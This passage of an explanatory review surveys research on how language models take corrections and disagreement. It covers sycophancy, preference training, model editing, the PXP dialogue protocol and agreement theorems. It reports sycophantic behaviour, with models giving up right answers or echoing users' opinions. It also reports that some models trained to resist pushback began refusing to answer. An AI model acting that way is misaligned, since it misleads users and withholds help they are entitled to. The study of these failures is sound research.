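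In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. By the end of instruction tuning, each model had reached at least 92% of the score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

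Instruction tuning had opposite effects on two measures. The first was how often models gave up a right answer about mathematics or medicine when faced with increasingly elaborate objections. Models with only pre-training did so 59% to 78% of the time, and instruction tuning lowered the rate to between 51% and 61%. The second was how often models echoed a user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, and instruction tuning raised that rate from about 72% to between 80% and 92%. The same training examples may make a model better at defending right answers and also more likely to echo its users' opinions.

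Given these results, changing preference training alone is unlikely to remove sycophancy from these models. The results may not apply to models trained on different, private data.

### Training models to resist and to accept

If people want a model to stop giving in, the obvious approach is to reward it for keeping right answers under pressure. Ma and colleagues did this with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. For each conversation x, the model learns from a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ by minimising

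L = −log σ(β × [log π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here π is the probability the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula uses which reply is better but not why, so the model could learn "do not give in without evidence" or simply "do not give in".

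Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task cut the rate at which it gave up right answers by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the rate at which evidence corrected its wrong answers by about 50 points. Training it only to accept evidence on arithmetic problems raised the rate at which it corrected wrong answers by 15 points, but also raised the rate at which it gave up right answers by 12. Training on both kinds of example together reduced the problem, but each of the four models still had at least one of the four datasets on which resisting pressure and accepting evidence did not improve together.

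Ma and colleagues found that many of the same parts of the network contribute to both behaviours, which may be why suppressing one affects the other. Lee found something similar by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to Qwen3-4B's activations. At sufficient strength, this reduced surrenders from 6.1% to zero but also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning in this experiment. In Lee's other tests, the internal signals for giving in and for correcting an error overlapped when replies were short but not when the model could reason at length. The conflict between resisting and accepting may therefore be less severe with longer reasoning.

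An earlier method had more success. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two language models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the model produced several alternative replies. Those trying to persuade used logic, emotion or claims of authority, while those responding were either receptive or resistant. The alternatives formed a tree of possible conversations, in which the score of each reply y was

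s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of the scores of the replies that follow it

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore earn a high score by leading to right answers later. The researchers paired high-scoring replies with low-scoring alternatives at the same point in a conversation. They then balanced the pairs so that the model had as many chances to learn to accept as to resist, and trained models on them. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B after another speaker had suggested a different answer.

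| Training | When the model was right and the suggestion wrong | When the model was wrong and the suggestion right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training models only to resist did not improve resistance on this test, partly because some of the trained models began refusing to answer. After the question "Are you sure?", the original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the accuracy of the model with balanced training stayed at about 73%.

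It is less clear whether the model had learned to judge reasons. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B with the balanced training, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the suggested one predicted with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. Adding the speakers' apparent confidence did not significantly improve the prediction. The analysis did not include the quality of the arguments, so arguments might have influenced the model by changing those probabilities. But a model that only compares how plausible two answers look could do well on trivia and still fail when a good explanation supports a surprising answer.

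This may be why Ma and colleagues had less success with their joint training. A reference note helps most when a model is wrong about what is plausible, and comparing the two answers is not enough in those cases.

### Editing one fact in the weights

A correction in the prompt lasts only for one conversation, so a developer who wants a permanent one without an external memory like TeachMe's has to change the model's weights. Model editing tries to do this for one fact at a time. Many methods look for a small change Δ to the weights θ that minimises

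−log P(new answer | question; θ + Δ) + λ × (change in answers to unrelated questions)

The first part makes the new answer likely. The second discourages side effects, and λ sets how much they count. The formula has no term for the consequences of the new fact. If the developer's sample of "unrelated" questions happens to include one about such a consequence, the second part will preserve the model's old answer to it.

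Suppose a model holds that modern British pennies are made of copper, and a developer edits its answer to "copper-plated steel". Several other answers should then change:

1. A modern penny contains steel.
2. A magnet attracts steel, which the model already believes.
3. So a magnet picks up a modern penny.
4. So a magnet can separate modern pennies from old bronze ones.

The edited model may give the new answer about the metal and still deny that a magnet picks up the coin. A language model can answer the magnet question without first working out what the coin is made of. It may have learned the two answers from different texts, through different weights, and the edit may have changed only one of them. Even if the model gets the magnet question wrong when it replies at once, it could get it right by first writing out what the coin is made of and then using the edited fact in the next step.

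Calling this a failure assumes that we know which other answers should change. Hase and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows. Earlier researchers had treated editing as belief revision and held that a model should stay logically consistent after an edit. Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems with this idea, in three groups: how to define the task, how to build tests for it, and whether language models have beliefs that can be edited.

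One problem is that many edits have consequences nobody can work out in advance. For example, an edit might make the model say that a magnet does not pick up a particular modern penny. The coin might be a fake, the magnet might be weak, or the model might be wrong about modern pennies in general. Each possibility would change different answers elsewhere, and the instruction to edit this one answer doesn't determine which to choose. Logic alone doesn't determine it either, as with the choice among beliefs in AGM revision.

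Another problem is that the facts may be vague. Earlier work on editing used claims like "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Before deciding what follows from this claim, a developer would have to know what counts as living paycheck to paycheck and whether "half" could mean 45%. Hase and colleagues propose testing edits on partly artificial data, where researchers can define the task more precisely.

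A narrow edit can be reasonable for a simple correction, and a developer might argue that most corrections are simple. If a museum has a new director, the developer only wants the model to give the right name, and a few tests would show whether it does. A narrow edit is not enough for an explanation, which is valuable because a listener can draw other conclusions from it. An edit that made the system stop recommending water for one description of a drooping plant would leave out almost everything the owner had explained.

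### Training on feedback and reasons

Further training can use many examples at once and can include what people wrote about them. One method starts with the model's answer and a person's written criticism of it. The model reads the criticism and produces a revised answer. A developer then trains it to give the revised answer without seeing the criticism, by minimising

L = −log P(revised answer | question)

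The criticism shapes the training data but does not appear in the formula. As a result, two different reasons can produce the same lesson. One owner might say that her plant needs no water because its soil is wet, and another might say the same of hers because it is dormant for the winter. Both criticisms lead to the revised answer "Do not water it". A model trained on these answers might learn to give that advice whenever leaves droop.

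Including the reason in the text that the model learns to write may help:

L = −log P(reason and revised answer | question)

The model now has to learn to mention wet soil in one case and dormancy in the other. It could still learn to produce a suitable reason without relying on it, so this training does not guarantee faithful explanations. To find out what the model had learned, a developer would need cases that separate the possibilities, such as a plant with drooping leaves and dry soil in midsummer.

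*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that such training also affected behaviour, such as answering "I don't know" and stopping after being told of an error. The training made a large difference to how readily Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers after pushback, but almost none in Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Developers therefore can't assume that data tested on one model will affect another in the same way.

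### How long a correction lasts and who can undo it

The available routes differ in how permanent a correction is and how easily people can check it.

| Where the correction goes | How long it lasts | Which answers it can affect | How to inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Until the conversation ends | Later answers in the same conversation | Read the text | Start a new conversation |
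| A stored note | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Questions for which the system retrieves it | Read the note | Delete it |
| An edit to one fact | As long as people use that version of the model | The edited question, similar wordings and some consequences | Test the model's answers | Reverse the edit or restore the old weights |
| Further training | As long as people use that version of the model | Potentially any answer | Test the model's answers | Restore the old weights |

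A model may not use a correction even when it is written in the conversation or a stored note, so these corrections also need testing. If the model gives a wrong answer, a person can check whether the correction was there and whether it was worded correctly. If the correction was made by changing the weights, the developer has no text to check and can only ask the model questions and compare its answers with those of the earlier version.

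Undoing a change to the weights is easy at first if the developer kept a copy of the old ones. It becomes harder after more training, because restoring the old copy also discards everything the model has learned since. Subtracting only the original change may not work either, because later training may have built on it.

The right choice depends partly on how many people the correction should reach. The owner's report of wet soil concerns one plant on one day, so it belongs in the conversation or in a dated note. The fact that root rot makes leaves droop would be useful to every owner, so a developer might have reason to train it into the model. She would also need to check that the model still recommends water for drooping plants in dry soil.

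## Exchanges that run over several turns

A person who corrects a system may be mistaken herself. If the system can reply with its reasons, she can check them, and the exchange can reveal a mistake by either side. Replies also show each side how the other understood what it said. If the houseplant's owner reports wet soil and the system tells her to move the plant out of the rain, she can see that it missed her point about rotting roots.

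People do not always use the extra turns. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes a trial run in which 28 people questioned a language model about a topic. One participant treated the model's answers as fixed and did not ask for shorter ones. Another blamed themselves for not knowing the topic afterwards, without considering that the model might have explained it badly.

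### The four tags of PXP

Baskar and colleagues built a protocol for two-way exchanges called PXP, short for "predict and explain". The two sides take turns sending messages about one case, such as an X-ray. Each message contains the sender's current prediction, its explanation and a tag. After the opening message, the sender chooses the tag by comparing its position with the message it has just received.

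| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | Ratify | Refute or revise |
| Predictions differ | Refute or revise | Reject |

In the two mixed cases, the sender first tries to learn from the message. If its new prediction and explanation both agree with the other side's, it sends "revise". Otherwise it sends "refute".

A program can easily check whether two diagnoses match, but checking whether two explanations agree is harder, and PXP does not specify how to do it. If both explanations are rules in formal logic, a program can test whether they are equivalent. Comparing explanations in prose usually requires a human judge or another language model.

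A session is one-way intelligible for a side if that side sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" and never sends "reject". It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both sides.

In the houseplant case, the system first diagnoses underwatering, citing the drooping leaves, while the owner diagnoses overwatering, citing the wet soil. She disagrees with both the prediction and the explanation, so under the original rules she must send "reject". The session then counts as intelligible for neither side, although her objection suggests she understood the system.

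*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) adapts PXP for language models and relaxes this rule. Neither side can send "reject" until the session has reached a set length. Before then, a side that disagrees about everything sends "revise" if it has changed its position since its last message and "refute" if it hasn't.

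Under these rules, the owner sends "refute" with her own diagnosis and reason. The system changes its diagnosis to too much water, cites the wet soil and sends "revise". The owner now agrees with both the diagnosis and the reason, so she sends "ratify". The system also sends "ratify", which ends the session. Each side has ratified and neither has rejected, so the session is two-way intelligible.

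Mestha and colleagues also adapt Michie's grades. A session is strongly intelligible for a side if every tag that side sends after the opening message is "ratify" or "revise", and ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one of those tags is "revise". The houseplant session is ultra-strongly intelligible for the system, but it is not strongly intelligible for the owner because she began with a refutation.

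### Early trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Mestha and colleagues tested their version on two tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the machine. In the first, Claude diagnosed 20 X-rays covering five conditions, such as pneumonia, and a database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports took the human's place. In the second, Claude planned how to synthesise 20 small drug molecules. The paper says in one place that the human side of the main drug test was a chemist on the research team, and in another that it was a database. Two chemists with different levels of training also worked through 20 sessions each. No session could exceed ten messages.

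| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays (median of five runs) | Drugs, main test | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Strong for Claude | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for Claude | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

The human side never met the ultra-strong standard. In the X-ray test it could not have done so, because the database never changed. Chemists could revise their views, but every session that was strong for the human side was one in which the human side ratified Claude's first answer and Claude ratified in return. A chemist who objected first and came round later would also fail the standard, so the zeros do not prove that nobody learned anything from Claude. The published algorithm even makes it impossible for a person's first reply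 to count as a revision, because it has no earlier message from her to compare it with. (The chemist in the main drug test chose tags by hand, which avoids this problem.)

In the main drug test, the two sides agreed within three messages in 8 sessions and after some refutations and revisions in another 7. The other 3 of the 18 two-way intelligible sessions seem not to have ended in full agreement.

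Claude's high scores for revision are also hard to interpret. Under the 2024 rules, any change of position can count as a revision, even a change from one wrong answer to another. Mestha and colleagues note that Claude could produce very different plans for the same molecule on different runs, so some of its "revisions" may have been random variation.

In the controlled tests, Claude could revise only if the revision improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its performance rose as the sessions got longer. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check. Claude still revised and ratified in those sessions, but its performance did not improve correspondingly.

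The 2024 work seems to be the latest published evidence on PXP with language models. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of the protocols that AI agents use to communicate, bases its description of PXP on that work.

### What the tags measure

PXP's definitions of intelligibility depend only on the sequence of tags, and Baskar and colleagues use imaginary machines to show what they can miss. A "compliant" machine revises its position to match whatever the person says, and its sessions count as two-way intelligible. A "lucky" machine predicts correctly by chance and explains its prediction with gibberish. If it keeps replacing one piece of gibberish with another, the session counts as one-way intelligible for the machine, which has apparently understood the person's objections, but not for the person.

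The definitions can also miss real understanding. A mathematician who finds the flaw in a machine's proof and ends the session has sent only "refute", so the session doesn't count as intelligible for her. Baskar and colleagues accept this because a refutation alone can't show whether she followed the proof. When they applied the tags to a radiologist's comments on 30 of a program's Covid diagnoses, they counted 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections. Only the 17 count as intelligible, which excludes every case where the radiologist found the program's reasons incomplete.

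A high rate of two-way intelligibility shows that the two sides often moved towards agreement or agreed from the start. Researchers would still have to test a person on new cases to find out whether she understood the machine.

The pattern of refutation and revision can still be very useful. Baskar and colleagues cite PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory results. Whenever a pathologist rejected one of its conclusions, the program had to change its rules to fit the correction. A pathologist with no programming experience expanded it from about 200 rules to 950 over about 120 working days. It then interpreted around 500 reports a day, and its conclusion and its reasons were both right about 92% of the time. A later system of the same kind was still interpreting about 8,000 reports a day in 2022. The pathologist was always the authority, so PEIRS didn't need a way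 to check whether a correction was sound.

### Settling a conflict one argument at a time

PXP can show that two explanations disagree but not which part is in dispute. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, break explanations into separate arguments. Each side has a private network in which arguments support or attack one another, and it gives every argument a starting score from 0 to 1. A scoring rule then computes each argument's final strength. Under one such rule, an argument with starting score v, supporters of combined strength S and attackers of combined strength A has a final strength of

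v + (1 − v) × (S − A) if S is greater than A, and v − v × (A − S) otherwise

Two supporters with strengths p and q have a combined strength of p + q − pq, and attackers combine in the same way. A side accepts a claim if the claim's strength is above 0.5 and rejects it if the strength is below 0.5.

The table uses the numbers from the paper's worked example but replaces its abstract letters with arguments about the houseplant. Each cell gives the starting score followed by the final strength.

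| Argument | Role | System | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant has had too much water | Disputed claim | 0.7 → 0.336 | 0.6 → 0.712 |
| Its drooping leaves point to thirst | Attacks the claim | 0.8 → 0.92 | 0.8 → 0.32 |
| Its roots are rotting | Supports the claim | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
| The leaves are also yellow | Supports the argument about thirst | 0.6 → 0.6 | Unaware of it |
| Leaves also droop when roots rot | Attacks the argument about thirst | Unaware of it | 0.6 → 0.6 |
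| The soil is soaking wet | Supports the argument about rot | Unaware of it | 0.5 → 0.5 |

The system rejects the claim and the owner accepts it. They start with the arguments they both know, about thirst and rot, which changes nothing. The system then mentions the yellow leaves. The owner gives this a score of only 0.2, so the strength of the claim falls to 0.648 for her and she still accepts it. If she had given it a score of 1, the strength would have fallen to 0.432 and she would have rejected the claim.

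She has two arguments left. The stronger is that leaves also droop when roots rot, and the other is that the soil is wet. If she uses the stronger one and the system gives it the same score as she does, the system's score for the claim rises to only 0.42, and the system still rejects the claim. If she mentions the wet soil, the score rises to 0.546 and the conflict is over. A side's strongest argument is therefore not always its most persuasive one. She can't see the system's scores, but she can add each argument in turn to those already made, recompute the claim's score using her own scores, and pick the argument that changes it more. This method correctly favours the wet soil.

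Rago and colleagues tested such strategies in simulations, using random networks of arguments and running 1,000 exchanges for each setting. The simulated person marked down new arguments by 0.2, to imitate people's tendency to favour what they already believe. When the machine gave up to four arguments at once and the person could not reply, only 8.6% of the conflicts ended in agreement. The table shows what happened when both sides could argue. Its last two columns are derived from the published rates at which the machine persuaded the person.

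| Score the machine gave to new arguments | Conflicts settled | Person changed sides | Machine changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% |

The most credulous machine settled the most conflicts, but mainly by giving in. At a score of 0.5, choosing arguments for their likely effect rather than their strength also raised the share of settled conflicts from 42.2% to 48.4%, and the machine won a larger share of them.

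The arguments in these simulations were random, so neither side was right and the results can't show whether such exchanges lead to the truth. The method also assumes that both sides argue honestly and agree on which arguments support or attack others. If a language model took part, its network of arguments would also have to be faithful to its actual reasoning.

### Why honest disagreement should not last

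In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot knowingly disagree under certain ideal conditions. If they start with the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for a claim, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. As *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) points out, this is true even if they have had completely different observations and experiences.

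Economists later showed that people who meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem, which doesn't itself describe a conversation, can reach agreement by taking turns stating their current probabilities. Suppose that one of nine numbered pots has root rot, that each pot is equally likely to have it, and that pots 3 and 4 contain orchids. A system and a gardener are estimating the probability that an orchid is sick. The system's camera can show whether the rot is in pots 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and it has shown that the rot is in pots 1–3. The gardener's moisture test can show whether it is in pots 1–4, pots 5–8 or pot 9, and it has shown that the rot is in pots 1–4. Each knows how the other's test works but not its result.

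The system states a probability of 1/3. The gardener learns nothing from this, because the system would have given the same figure if its camera had pointed to pots 4–6. The gardener states 1/2, since two of pots 1–4 contain orchids, and the system repeats 1/3. The gardener can now rule out pot 4, because if the camera had pointed to pots 4–6, the system would have inferred from the gardener's 1/2 that the rot was in pot 4 and raised its probability to 1. The gardener therefore also arrives at 1/3.

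Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), asked how long such conversations might take. He proved that two people with a common prior will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages on the order of

1 / (δ × ε²)

To have a 90% chance of agreeing to within 0.1, two people need at most on the order of a thousand messages, and many conversations would be far shorter. Surprisingly, this limit doesn't depend on how much the two people know. It also holds if they send two-bit summaries instead of exact probabilities.

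Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice replies that she would say 90%. In a real conversation, most people in Alice's place would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. But if the two met Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because he would treat her figure as a summary of everything she knows.

People fail to agree partly because they discard evidence they dislike, argue for sport and doubt each other's honesty. Aaronson thinks the deeper question is why people would have different priors at all. He considers the view that apparent differences in priors come from different experiences, but this pushes the question back to what people were like before those experiences. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, either. Aaronson designed a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate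 it, but concedes that the procedure is too slow to be practical.

A person and a language model are even further from the ideal, because they learned from different sources, life and text, and neither can write down a prior for the other to inspect. The gardener also had to know what the camera could distinguish, whereas users rarely know what information a model has. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends Aaronson's analysis to people and AI systems that start with different priors. The parties must first take extra steps to reach a common prior, and the limit on the number of messages after that grows with the seventh power of the number of parties.

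Even ideal reasoners can agree without combining what they know. Suppose Alice sees one of two tossed fair coins, Bob sees the other, and both want to know whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of 1/2 whatever they see, so they agree and learn nothing from each other. If Alice adds that her coin landed heads, Bob knows the answer. Explanations can therefore settle questions that exchanging probabilities does not.

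### Calibration instead of a common prior

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the common prior with a condition that people can check against records. In their example, a doctor and a model assess one patient after another. The model was trained on data from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two take turns stating a probability until they agree, and then they find out what was wrong.

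The condition is that each side's estimates must be calibrated given the other side's last message. For example, across all the cases where the doctor has just put the chance of disease at 30% and the model replies with 60%, 60% of the patients must turn out to have the disease. The model's estimates must be as accurate for every other pair of numbers and at every stage of the conversation, and so must the doctor's when replying to the model.

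If both sides are calibrated in this way, their conversations cannot go on for long. Whenever one side moves more than ε from the other's last figure, the squared error falls by more than ε² on average. While at least a share δ of all conversations are unsettled, each round lowers the average squared error by at least δε². That error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds, which matches Aaronson's limit. Because the error falls each round, the agreed figures are also more accurate than either side's first ones, which Aumann's theorem does not guarantee.

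Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model meet the condition. Nobody can apply it to a doctor, and the proof does not show that real doctors are calibrated in this way. The guarantee applies to a long series of cases with known outcomes, so it offers little help with a single question whose answer nobody will learn. In another version, the doctor names the treatment that seems best instead of giving a probability. This is closer to how people talk, but neither version includes reasons.

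### How agreement can be false

Aaronson considered only how fast people come to agree with each other, not whether they also agree with reality. Two people who ignored all their evidence and always answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. Both sides in Aaronson's theorem do use their evidence, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when an agreed estimate is approximately correct as open.

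Agreement means little if one side would have agreed to anything. A sycophantic model gives way to any firm objection, and its new answer gets the same "revise" tag as one changed for good reasons. A user can test for sycophancy by opening a new session and objecting just as firmly to the answer she believes is right. If the model gives way again, its earlier agreement wasn't evidence that she was right. People can also give in, especially to a system that argues persuasively.

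Both sides may also share an error. If a chemist and a language model have both learned from textbooks that a reaction works when it doesn't, the chemist will ratify the model's plan at once, and the session will count as strongly intelligible for both under PXP. A common prior doesn't prevent this, since two people who start with the same mistake can reason perfectly and reach the same wrong conclusion. A third opinion doesn't help either if it comes from a similar source. In the X-ray trial, the model that judged whether explanations agreed was apparently also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it may have missed the same errors as the model it was judging.

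Two sides that share an error can discover it only through evidence that does not depend on it. Baskar and colleagues prove that if one side has learned the true answer from an infallible source and sticks to it, any consensus it reaches with the other side will be correct. Real sources are fallible, but an experiment can serve a similar purpose. The chemist can try the reaction, and the houseplant's owner can take the plant out of its pot and look at the roots.

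Finally, the two sides may mean different things by the same words. PXP assumes that both apply the same test of whether two explanations agree, and Baskar and colleagues suggest that the parties establish this common ground before they start. This step is easy to overlook when the explanations are in ordinary language. The owner and the system may both ratify "do not water while the soil is wet", although she counts soil as wet if its surface is damp and the system counts it as wet only if it is damp all the way down. They can discover the difference by applying the rule to a new case, such as soil that is damp on the surface but dry beneath. She will leave the plant alone, and the system will recommend water.
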